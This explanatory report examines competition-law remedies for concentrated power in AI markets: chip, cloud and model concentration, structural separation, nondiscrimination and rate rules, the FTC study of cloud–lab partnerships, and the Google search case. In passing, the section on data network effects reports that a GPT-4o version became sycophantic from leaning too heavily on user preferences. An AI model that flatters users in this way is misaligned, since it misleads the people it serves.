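# Antimonopoly and competition-law remedies for concentrated power in AI

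## Where AI markets are concentrated, and why it matters

A few companies supply most of the chips, rented computing power and leading models that AI products run on. Whether law can keep them from controlling the technology is a question of competition policy that also arose with railways, telephone networks and electric grids.

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, forbids cartels, monopolization and harmful mergers, and agencies and courts enforce it mostly through individual cases. The antimonopoly tradition includes antitrust as well as utility-style regulation, industrial policy, cooperatives and public options, which are services that government provides alongside private ones. Much of the argument about AI is over when to intervene. Antitrust works largely ex post, meaning that an enforcer examines one deal or one firm's conduct and tries to prove harm. An ex ante rule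 binds every firm it covers before anyone has shown harm. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) would keep antitrust enforcement but rely mainly on ex ante rules, because a court case can take years and then settles the conduct of only one company.

### From a chatbot query down to the chip

Their argument starts from the AI stack, the layers on which an AI product depends. When someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, for example, the application passes the request to a model, which in their 2024 account was OpenAI's GPT-4. The model runs in a data centre belonging to Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, on processors that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

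Many companies compete in the application layer. Some build applications on their own models. Others either download another company's model or reach it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Developers who use an API depend on a supplier that may also be a competitor.

A count of firms is the useful measure of concentration at the model layer. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as the companies working at the frontier. This count measures which firms can build the most capable systems, not which sell the most. Even Sitaraman, in his short early-2025 essay *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, called this layer "more competitive" than those beneath it, though he added that its newer firms were "well-resourced juggernauts".

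The best statistics are for cloud computing. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, a release of data from Synergy Research Group, gives Amazon 28 percent of the world market in the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 14 percent. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the market had grown to $168 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, and that over the year Google had gained three percentage points and Amazon had lost three. Amazon held 29 percent a year earlier, so its share was then about 26 percent. These shares are only a rough guide to who controls computing for AI, because they measure business spending on cloud infrastructure of every kind. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives the three companies a combined 67 percent, but that figure is probably calculated on a different basis from Synergy's separate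 shares, since CRN reported 68 percent for a quarter in which those shares add up to 63.

The available market shares for chips are older. Analysts whom Narechania and Sitaraman cite put Nvidia's share of the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI at between 80 and 95 percent in 2023. That range excludes the specialised processors that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which have since become a more serious alternative. TSMC had 58.5 percent of contract chipmaking in 2022, against 15.8 percent for Samsung. TSMC's share covers chips for all purposes and understates its position in AI, because only Samsung could also make comparably small, powerful chips. The Dutch firm ASML has a monopoly on the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The machines cost up to $200 million each.

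### What drives the concentration

Training a model costs a great deal once, and answering one more query with it costs little. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. From this cost structure Narechania argued, in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, markets that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is that

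C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

however two firms might divide the output between them. Take a fixed training cost F and a constant cost c for each query. One firm then spends F + cQ, two firms spend 2F + cQ, and the single firm saves exactly F.

In this simple case the inequality holds however small F is, so meeting the formal condition shows little. The size of F relative to the other costs matters more. Goldstein and Salib roughly estimate that OpenAI spends about $1 billion to train a model and perhaps $5 billion to answer its users' queries, and takes in more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, a second training run would raise total costs by a sixth. That is wasteful, but two firms splitting the same revenue could each still cover these costs. The estimates leave out research, however, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier labs were losing a lot of money when they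 wrote. The condition can also fail if a firm runs short of capacity and its costs per query start to rise. McNish (2026) thinks the strict definition has made natural monopoly "a unicorn", something that can be described but is never found, and proposes a five-part test for regulators to use instead. Narechania made only a conditional claim, that natural monopoly is most likely where the costs of development and computation are especially high and network effects are especially strong.

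The fear that network effects from user data would concentrate AI markets was reasonable in 2022 but looks weaker now. A company with many users can train on what they ask and how they respond, improve its product and attract more users, while a latecomer lacks this data. But labs have come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the right ones. For this, labs need well-built problems and test environments, which are scarce. Goldstein and Salib consider user data close to irrelevant to this kind of training, and point out that OpenAI made a version of GPT-4o sycophantic by relying too heavily on user preferences. They allow that user data could regain importance as labs train models for work in the physical world. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market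 institute, goes further and calls the worry about control over data "unjustified and overstated".

The causes of concentration are harder to remove lower in the stack, in cloud computing and chips. A cloud provider has to build data centres before it earns anything, and its customers find it hard to leave. They must rewrite software, hire engineers who know another system, and often pay "egress fees" to take their own data out. Some businesses have said that a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch. Chips are scarce as well as expensive, so sellers can choose their buyers. TSMC put Apple's orders ahead of other customers' during a shortage, and Narechania and Sitaraman cite reports from 2023 that Nvidia preferred not to allot many chips to companies trying to compete with it.

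Some firms are vertically integrated, meaning they operate in several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Microsoft is in a similar position, partly through its investment in OpenAI, one of several stakes that cloud companies hold in AI labs. A newcomer may therefore have to enter two or three layers at once. Integration can also help competition, since Google's chips are among the few alternatives to Nvidia's. Narechania and Sitaraman leave open whether combining chips with cloud computing does more good than harm.

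### The harms, economic and political

Narechania and Sitaraman name four kinds of harm. The most familiar is economic. A dominant supplier can overcharge, copy its customers' products, buy up possible rivals or practise self-preferencing, which means favouring its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. For example, a model developer could give its own applications early access to a better model. Investors who expect such treatment may decline to fund the rival. Concentration also makes supply fragile. A war over Taiwan or a failure at one large cloud provider could stop thousands of unrelated services, and a flaw in a widely used model would reappear in every application built on it. Concentration widens inequality because the returns go to a small group of executives, shareholders and countries. It also gives a few companies political influence, through lobbying and through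 their control of the systems people use to find information.

Economists have begun to work out how the economic harm might worsen the inequality. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model AI as an input that a country's firms import from a foreign monopolist, so the monopolist's profits leave the economy. The model fits countries with no AI industry, and they suggest it may also approximate a country whose AI companies' profits reach few of its residents.

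In the simplest version of the model, there are two industries that employ both skilled and unskilled workers, and only one uses AI. The effect of AI's price on unskilled wages depends on which industry relies more on unskilled labour. If the AI-using industry is the more skill-intensive one, more expensive AI shrinks it and raises unskilled wages, much as a tariff on a labour-saving import would. But that industry may start out relying more on unskilled workers, become the more skill-intensive one as AI arrives, and then switch back when AI is so cheap that it replaces skilled workers too. At those very low prices, unskilled wages can be lower than they were before AI existed, and a price rise lowers them further because the industry contracts and needs fewer of its remaining unskilled workers. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm" because cheap AI displaces the workers and market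 power then hurts them again.

Athey and Scott Morton's main model adds many competing firms and lets the monopolist charge both a flat fee for access and a fee for each use. The usage fee raises each firm's running costs and so its prices. Firms must recover the access fee from sales, and because households spend a fixed share of income on the industry's products, a higher access fee means fewer firms and less variety. They find that capping one fee leads the monopolist to collect more through the other. Regulating both, together with policies that help the rest of the economy absorb displaced workers, can raise national welfare. Double harm is possible, depending on how the demand for skills shifts, but the model cannot be used to determine whether actual economies will pass through that range. The finding about fees is more immediately useful to a regulator considering a cap on only one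 of them.

Political influence needs separate treatment because a firm can have political power without market power. Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing its customers to rivals. Political power is its ability to shape what governments do and what citizens hear. An order to split a cloud business from a model business would remove one company's reason to favour its own models, but it would leave two very rich companies that both want light regulation. Goldstein and Salib, who expect no AI monopoly, imagine a world in 2045 where four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and fierce competition holds their margins to about 1 percent. None has market power, yet Goldstein and Salib still describe them as "immensely powerful". Winning every antitrust case in that world would not reassure someone whose chief worry is democracy.

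### Rivalry among model makers, and the dispute over open models

The strength of the case for intervention depends a good deal on the layer of the industry. There is substantial evidence of competition among model makers. Over two or three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI could each plausibly claim at some point to have the best model. Two start-ups overtook Google, which had looked like the natural monopolist in 2017 because it had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had plenty of money and data centres. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI once charged $10 for o3 to read a million tokens (fragments of text), and in August 2025 it charged $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Price cuts are weaker evidence of competition than the changes of leadership, since a monopolist whose costs are falling will often cut its prices too.

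Several developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Goldstein and Salib estimate that these developers are about six months behind the frontier. They expect the gap to stay short because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been halving roughly every eight months, and because ability rises slowly with computing, so a developer that spends far less ends up only somewhat behind. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in late 2024 reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a model well ahead of GPT-4. That figure excludes the research that made the low cost possible, but they reply that OpenAI's published figure omits such costs too.

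This is a good argument against lasting monopoly prices for models, but we can infer less from it about who can stay at the frontier. If a lead lasts six months, a lab must pay for the next training run almost as soon as it has finished the last, and only very well-funded companies can keep doing that. Customers who need the most capable system available will have about four suppliers, while those who can wait will have many.

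Narechania and Sitaraman anticipated the argument that open models reduce concentration, and were sceptical of it. They observed that openness comes in degrees and that some licences protect the licensor. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1, for example, required its permission for any application with more than 700 million users. Narechania and Sitaraman also predicted that open models "may quickly fall behind" integrated proprietary ones, which has not happened. Their main reply is that open models still need chips and data centres, so those lower layers stay as concentrated as before and their owners remain free to squeeze anyone who builds on them.

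Cloud figures allow a rough test of that reply. Open models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, but over the same period the combined market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose from 61 percent to 62 and then 63, according to heise online's *Cloud Market*. New competitors have entered the market. Quarterly revenue at CoreWeave, a specialist in renting out GPUs, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, and Anthropic and SpaceX joined Synergy's list of the ten largest providers in 2026. But CoreWeave's revenue was little more than 1 percent of the market at the end of 2025. Open models have not yet weakened the three companies' dominance, though they probably do help customers somewhat, since a company that holds the weights can run them on whichever cloud it likes, an advantage that Narechania and Sitaraman pass over.

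Goldstein and Salib do not really dispute this. They confine their analysis to models and set vertical integration aside. They agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, but take no position on whether AMD, Intel and Google will erode Nvidia's position. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The case for treating AI as a monopoly problem is strong for chips and cloud computing, and for models it rests mainly on what chip and cloud companies might do to the labs and developers that depend on them.

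## Separation and utility-style rules for AI

American law developed rules to restrain the owners of railways, telephone networks and power lines, who could once treat their customers much as cloud companies might now treat AI labs. Narechania and Sitaraman take most of their remedies from this law, which they call the law of networks, platforms and utilities. They explain what firms in each layer of the AI stack should have to do, but leave open whether Congress, an agency or in some cases the courts should require it. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) goes further by drafting a bill for the cloud layer. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the research centre that Sitaraman directs, published the draft.

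### Separating the cloud from models and applications

Structural separation forbids a firm in one line of business from operating in another. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply it to cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could then rent computing to companies that build models and applications, but could not own those companies.

Separation rules for AI have a precedent in the Hepburn Act of 1906. A railroad that owned a coal mine had a reason to carry its own coal more cheaply or sooner than a competitor's. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 had already banned discriminatory rates and made railroads disclose their prices. The Hepburn Act went further and barred railroads from carrying the products of companies in which they had a stake, with an exception for one commodity.

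That order of events fits Narechania and Sitaraman's view that separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment. A regulator enforcing equal treatment has to audit prices and service, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. Enforcing separation mainly requires finding out which businesses a company owns.

Ramzanali would separate the business of renting out computing from the business of selling what runs on it. The first includes servers, storage and the basic tools for running software on them, while the second includes AI models, AI applications and finished software that customers use over the internet. Starting twelve months after the bill became law, no company could own both kinds of business, and the separated companies could not share directors or staff. The ban would cover cloud companies of every size and their parent companies.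 Because it would also forbid them to own a business that merely uses AI models, Amazon would probably have to give up either its cloud business or its online shop.

The draft does not cover computing that a company uses only for itself, so Meta could go on training models in its own data centres. Google could presumably do the same after selling its cloud business. This form of separation would stop a cloud company from favouring its own models over its customers' models, but a lab that owned its data centres would keep any cost advantage they gave it.

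Other dividing lines are possible. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests, for example, that the law could bar chip designers from investing in AI developers.

### Equal terms and regulated prices

A cloud company that owns no models can still turn customers away or overcharge them. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore add a nondiscrimination rule requiring a firm to serve all customers on the same terms and at published prices. The rule could also apply without separation, in which case an integrated firm would have to treat rivals as it treats its own businesses. They suggest it for cloud companies, sellers of data and model access, and, while chips are scarce, chip designers and manufacturers. Under rate regulation, a stricter approach, a regulator sets the price at a level that covers the firm's costs and a reasonable return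 on its capital.

In a hypothetical example, a cloud firm spends 60 on the computing behind one unit of an AI service and charges a rival lab 100 for the same computing. The rival and the firm's own model business each have 20 of other costs, and both sell the service for 110. The rival loses 10 on each unit (110 − 100 − 20), while the cloud firm earns 30 (110 − 60 − 20). This is a price squeeze, in which a supplier charges rivals so much for an input, relative to the final price, that they cannot compete profitably. American courts have made price-squeeze claims hard to win.

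The table shows profits per unit. The last two columns split the proceeds of the firm's own service between its cloud business and its model business.

| Rule | Price of computing | Rival lab | Cloud business | Model business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 to the rival, 60 internally | −10 | 0 | 30 |
| Equal pricing | 100 | −10 | 40 | −10 |
| Separation | about 90 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Regulated price | 66 | 24 | 6 | 24 |

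Equal pricing by itself changes only the firm's internal bookkeeping. Its model business now records a loss of 10 and its cloud business records a profit of 40, but its shareholders still collect 30 and the rival still loses money.

Separation removes the motive for the squeeze, because a cloud company without a model business gains nothing by driving labs out. No lab can survive paying 100, so the company would have to lower its price to about 90. It could still overcharge, because at 90 it takes the entire profit of 30 and leaves the labs none. A regulated price of 66, which is cost plus 10 percent, leaves each lab 24.

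The same numbers also support an argument against worrying about squeezes. The integrated firm could have charged the rival 90 from the start and earned 30 on each sale to it, the same as it earns on its own service. Excluding the rival therefore brings no immediate gain, so the firm must expect a later benefit. It might plan to raise the price of the service above 110 once the rival is gone, or it might fear that a successful lab would one day build its own data centres. A squeeze also works only if the rival cannot switch to another cloud.

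The weakness of rate regulation is that the regulator must know that the computing costs 60. In a real data centre, where the same chips serve many customers and lose value quickly, that figure is an estimate, and the company has an incentive to inflate it. Ramzanali's draft makes cloud companies publish all their prices but does not set rates. It bans volume discounts, free credits, egress fees and bundles that combine cloud computing with unrelated products. It also forbids cloud companies to use private information about a customer's activity to plan competing products. The ban on credits would make it harder for cloud companies to buy loyalty, but start-ups that rely on free computing would pay more at first.

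### Making it easier to switch

Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to leave a supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman compare them to the rule that lets telephone customers keep their numbers when they change companies. A developer might want to train a model on one cloud and run it on another, or to replace an OpenAI model with one from Google. For the second case, they suggest a common API that would let an application send the same requests to either company's model with little rewriting.

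Ramzanali's draft would require cloud companies to transfer customers' data for free and pay for the interfaces that connect their products to competitors' products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish a yearly list of covered products, choosing widely used ones that are technically feasible to connect.

Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to use federated learning to share what they learn from users. Each participant trains a copy of a shared model on data that it keeps to itself, then sends the changes to a coordinator, which combines them into a new shared version. No application would then be the only one to benefit from its users' data. The drawback is that competitors would have less reason to make improvements if they had to share them all.

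### Public computing, cooperatives and subsidies

Government could also run a public cloud, which would give researchers and start-ups an alternative to private providers. Private companies would have to take its prices into account. Narechania and Sitaraman expect a public cloud to increase competition only marginally. They cite Japan, which in 2023 was building a public supercomputer for companies working on AI.

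The American counterpart is the National AI Research Resource, a proposed programme to give researchers computing power and data. Its planners listed commercial cloud services as a possible source of computing power. If the government only rented capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the programme would help researchers but also send more money to the dominant companies. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want at least some of the machines to be public. In their earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, they also propose public data warehouses that researchers and qualified businesses could use.

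Cooperatives address the problem through ownership, since customers who own their supplier gain little by overcharging themselves. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures restricted voting rights in turnpike, canal and banking companies to give power to the customers who held shares. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government own together, and AI models in which people earn a stake by contributing data. The research cloud is more practical, since a frontier lab needs far more capital than its users are likely to provide.

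Industrial policy applies mainly to chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductor programmes. The Commerce Department aimed for at least two large manufacturing clusters but did not promise that different companies would run them. Narechania and Sitaraman do not oppose the subsidies, but they want officials to make competition a criterion for awarding grants and government contracts, so that public money does not simply enlarge the leading firms.

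### Objections to separation

A firm that designs chips, data centres and models together can fit each to the others, and separation might lose the savings this brings. Narechania and Sitaraman accept this possibility for chips and cloud computing, and would leave those two layers joined for now. They are more willing to separate cloud computing from models, which they expect to increase innovation. They think start-ups would find it easier to raise money, and they argue that rules separating network operators from online services helped the early internet grow. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much a cloud company learns from training its own models on its own machines.

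Ramzanali adds that a break-up need not hurt shareholders. The parent company exchanges one asset for another, stock markets often value conglomerates below the sum of their parts, and an independent cloud company might win customers who dislike buying from a competitor. This argument addresses the fear of confiscation better than the fear of lost efficiency. It also raises the question of why the companies have not split up voluntarily.

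Labs depend on cloud companies for capital as well as computing, and strict separation could cut off that capital. Ramzanali's draft would ban stakes of 25 percent or more, and smaller stakes that bring access to competitively sensitive information or influence over strategy, but it appears to allow small passive holdings. Cloud companies would probably invest less under these rules. The best-known labs could look for other backers, but newer labs, which competition policy most needs to help, might struggle to find them.

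Competition with China became a more prominent objection in early 2025, after the success of DeepSeek and a speech by Vice President J.D. Vance against "excessive regulation". Sitaraman replied that long-term innovation depends on competition and that monopolies innovate less because nobody threatens them. DeepSeek's success partly supports this reply, since a small company did well against much richer ones. But the reply is about the long run, and breaking up the three largest cloud companies within twelve months could slow them down in the short run. Someone who thinks the next two years will decide the contest with China has little reason to accept that slowdown.

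Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee. The danger is smallest with separation, which leaves officials little to negotiate, and greater with rate regulation, which requires constant talks with companies about costs. Licensing is more troubling still, because limits on entry would protect existing labs from newcomers. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest in their brief that such limits might also prevent wasteful investment in models, as they could have among the railroads that built competing tracks and then went bankrupt.

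Narechania and Sitaraman trust agencies more than courts because agencies have greater expertise, take public comments and respond to elections. But rules can be unstable when agencies respond to elections. The Federal Communications Commission has repeatedly adopted and repealed net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful content, and in 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the legal basis for the latest version. A statute would be harder to undo than an agency rule, though it would also be harder to pass.

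### Whether the rules would outlast the technology

The most general objection is the "pacing problem", that technology changes faster than regulators can respond. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that models change quickly but the structure of the industry, which their rules govern, does not. They also invoke the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Regulators know too little to act well early in a technology's life, and by the time they know enough, the industry is powerful enough to resist them.

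The dilemma is a reason not to wait, but acting early can also be risky, because a mistaken rule can gain defenders too. The argument for early rules therefore depends heavily on whether the industry's structure is stable.

The claim has held up well for cloud computing since 2024. The same three companies still have about the same combined share of the market, and switching costs still keep customers from leaving, so a separation rule from 2024 would still address a current problem.

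The claim looks weaker for models. Federated learning was meant to offset an advantage from user data, but that advantage now looks much smaller. A law that required data sharing in 2024 would have imposed real burdens to solve a shrinking problem. Open models have also stayed closer to the frontier than Narechania and Sitaraman expected.

The boundary between layers has also shifted. Anthropic, for example, is now both one of the largest cloud providers and a leading lab. A lab that sells access to its model through an API might count as a cloud provider, a software seller or both. Under Ramzanali's draft, which sets no minimum company size, that classification could determine whether the lab may keep its own model. A legislature could reduce this risk by writing the basic separation into statute and letting an agency revise the technical definitions, much as NIST would revise its list of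 interoperable products each year.

### What lawmakers have adopted and proposed

Subsidies for chipmaking are the main item on this list that the United States has adopted. The CREATE AI Act, a 2023 bill, would have written the National AI Research Resource into law, with a mix of public and commercial computing. Congress did not pass two earlier bills on digital platforms, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 and the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023. According to Ramzanali, these two bills would probably have applied to Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's ownership of their cloud businesses.

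Nondiscrimination has more support from both parties. MLex's *US senators introduce legislation to challenge Big Tech abuses* (2026) reports that the Republican Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in June 2026. The House version from 2021 would have barred large platforms from favouring their own services over those of businesses that use the platform. Federal agencies and state attorneys general could enforce the new bill. Don't Break What Works (2026), an industry campaign, warned the same day that the bill would "break" free Google services and Amazon's two-day shipping. Swarztrauber (2026), in *Big Tech Says These Bills Will Break the Internet*, calls such predictions far-fetched and says they spread because of the industry's money. Five years of failed attempts are consistent with the Collingridge dilemma's claim that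 a technology is hard to control once it is entrenched, though bills fail for many other reasons.

The most direct proposal for AI comes from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026) describes her October plan to require every AI company to hold a federal charter, modeled on bank charters, and to separate AI companies from the large technology platforms. The government could shut down a company that broke the terms of its charter. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that when she was asked on 1 December whether Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, she said it would.

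Her plan is a framework rather than a finished bill, and it combines separation with safety testing, payments to the public and limits on surveillance, any of which could lose it votes. Separation by itself can attract Republicans. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* describes a 2026 bill from Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Josh Hawley that would ban vertical integration in health care, where a single company may own insurers, hospitals and pharmacies.

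## Merger review and monopoly cases: the FTC under Lina Khan and after

While these bills are pending in Congress, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, must rely on statutes that mostly date from 1890 and 1914. Lina Khan, a legal scholar known for her criticism of Amazon, chaired the FTC from 2021 until January 2025, when President Trump replaced her with Andrew Ferguson.

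### How a case runs, and why plaintiffs struggle

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before completing certain large deals. The agencies normally have 30 days to decide whether to make a "second request" for many more documents, which delays the deal until the companies comply. An agency that still objects must go to court and show that the deal may substantially lessen competition. The delay gives the agencies some leverage because buyers often give up rather than wait. In December 2021, under Khan, the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also use. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

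Monopoly cases take much longer than merger reviews. Investigators often collect documents for more than a year before filing a complaint. The two sides then exchange evidence and go to trial. If the government wins, the judge holds separate hearings on the remedy, and either side can appeal. The company can usually carry on as before throughout this process. Charging a high price is not illegal in itself, so the government must prove that the company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product.

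Three Supreme Court decisions make this even harder. One of them, *Brooke Group* (1993), requires a plaintiff who alleges predatory pricing to show that the defendant charged less than its costs and was likely to recover the losses later through higher prices. If a large company sold access to its model at a loss, the plaintiff would have to argue over whether training counts as a cost of each query, because the Court never settled which measure of cost to use. The plaintiff would also have to predict a price rise in a market where prices have been falling.

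*Trinko* (2004) concerned Verizon, which had given competitors poor access to its local telephone network. The Supreme Court held that a company generally has no antitrust duty to help its rivals. It left a narrow exception, drawn from a case in which a ski company ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor. A cloud company would therefore be fairly safe if it had never offered its best chips to outside labs, but more exposed if it had served a lab for years and cut it off when the lab became a competitor. The Court also reasoned that antitrust adds little where a regulator already polices access, so a nondiscrimination rule for cloud computing could make antitrust suits over the same conduct harder to win.

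The Court combined the two ideas in *linkLine* (2009). Internet providers complained that AT&T charged them almost as much for wholesale access as it charged its own customers at retail. The Court ruled that if AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell them access, and its retail price was not below cost, the narrow gap between the prices did not violate antitrust law. The cloud company in the earlier price-squeeze example would win on this reasoning, because it charges 110 for a service that costs it 80.

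The Court worried that judges would set prices badly and that forced sharing would discourage investment. Those worries are reasonable, but as a result much of what a cloud company could do to a dependent lab falls outside antitrust law. Exclusive contracts, bundling and mergers are easier to challenge, and enforcers have concentrated on them.

### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain three partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published their findings a year later in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which includes these publicly reported sums:

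| Partnership | Investment | Lab's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. FTC staff called this "circular spending". Such spending reduces the investor's risk because much of the money returns as cloud revenue. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

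The investors' rights varied. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, while Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits that was reportedly capped at $92 billion. Some contracts also required the lab to consult the cloud company or notify it before making important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one lab could not release a new model through its own API before putting it on its partner's cloud, so it could not use better models to draw customers away from that cloud.

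FTC staff worried that a cloud company with a stake in one lab might withhold scarce computing power from others. In a 2023 document, one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed GPUs for short periods. The document is good evidence of scarcity but doesn't show favouritism. Staff also thought the partnerships could make it hard for labs to switch cloud providers. OpenAI, for example, was apparently still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their first deal. The cloud companies, which build competing models, could also see their partners' finances, customer usage and development methods.

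In the study, staff wrote that they had not assessed whether any conduct was illegal and that measuring the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond their scope. Some of the partnerships' terms changed soon afterwards. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing but kept a right of first refusal, which it gave up in October.

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the study, according to the FTC's announcement, but the two Republicans, Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the section on risks in separate concurring and dissenting statements. Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry, and advised readers to skip that section. He still wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers to protect themselves from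 competition. Holyoak (2025) suggested that future work examine whether such agreements restrict free speech. When the study began, the Democrat Rebecca Slaughter had warned that studying a market is no substitute for enforcement (Fortune, 2024).

Ferguson's criticism of the study's predictions is fair, since staff hedged nearly all of them. His dissent did not challenge the study's account of the contracts, which is a more lasting contribution than the predictions.

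Ferguson also inherited an investigation of Microsoft from Khan. In late 2024 the FTC sent the company a broad demand for information, and Bloomberg (2025) reported the following March that staff were still pursuing the investigation. About a third of the questions concerned AI, including whether Microsoft had dropped some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) describes new demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. The FTC was asking whether Microsoft made Windows and Office harder to use on rival clouds, and how it bundled AI into those products. As of February 2026 the FTC had not decided whether to bring a case.

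### The Google search case as a test of speed

The Justice Department's case against Google over internet search is the best available measure of how long a large monopoly case takes. Its timetable is that of a largely successful case, since the government won on liability, although Google won several of the main arguments over remedies.

| Date | Google search case | OpenAI's recent release |
|---|---|---|
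| October 2020 | The Justice Department and a group of states file their complaint | GPT-3 (June 2020) |
| September 2023 | The trial begins | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| August 2024 | Judge Amit Mehta rules that Google broke the law | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| September 2025 | Mehta rules on the remedy | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| January and February 2026 | Google and the Justice Department appeal | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |

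Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine. Google paid more than $26 billion for this in 2021. At the remedy hearing, the government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and CBS News' *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today* reported that the case could lead to a break-up. Mehta refused to order a sale, and he let Google keep paying for default placement.

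He did ban exclusive contracts, both for search and for Google's Gemini app. Google may pay a phone maker to install Gemini but may not stop it from installing ChatGPT too. Google must also give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data about how people use search. These requirements partly overlap with its duties in the EU. AI companies can qualify, which matters because a chatbot needs a good search index to answer questions about recent events.

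The slow pace of the case helped Google avoid a harsher remedy. Chatbots barely existed as products when the government sued, but by 2025 they had become the most plausible challengers to Google's search engine, and Judge Mehta treated their arrival as a reason for caution. Google also kept the benefit of its exclusive contracts for almost five years after the complaint, and it built Gemini during that time. But the delay let Mehta cover Gemini in the remedy, which a judge ruling in 2021 could not have done.

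The appeal is still undecided. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly but reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google replies that it competed on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the complaint (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Meanwhile, the parties are still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the remedy, and Google objects that enforcers are demanding more than Mehta ordered (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

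Other judges have been just as reluctant to break companies up. The FTC lost its case against Meta and is appealing. In September 2026 a Virginia court unsealed a ruling that requires Google to open up its advertising technology but lets it keep the business. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the agencies' record at 0–3 in attempts to break up large technology companies. Separating cloud computing from AI models would therefore probably require a statute.

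### Nvidia, Hugging Face and small targets

Merger review should be faster than a monopoly case, since it can stop a combination before it happens. Its most important current test in AI is Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models and data. The site hosts more than 3 million models, and over 18 million developers use it. Nvidia announced the deal on 3 September 2026. 方 (2026) reports in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that the $12.93 billion price includes up to $1 billion to retain employees.

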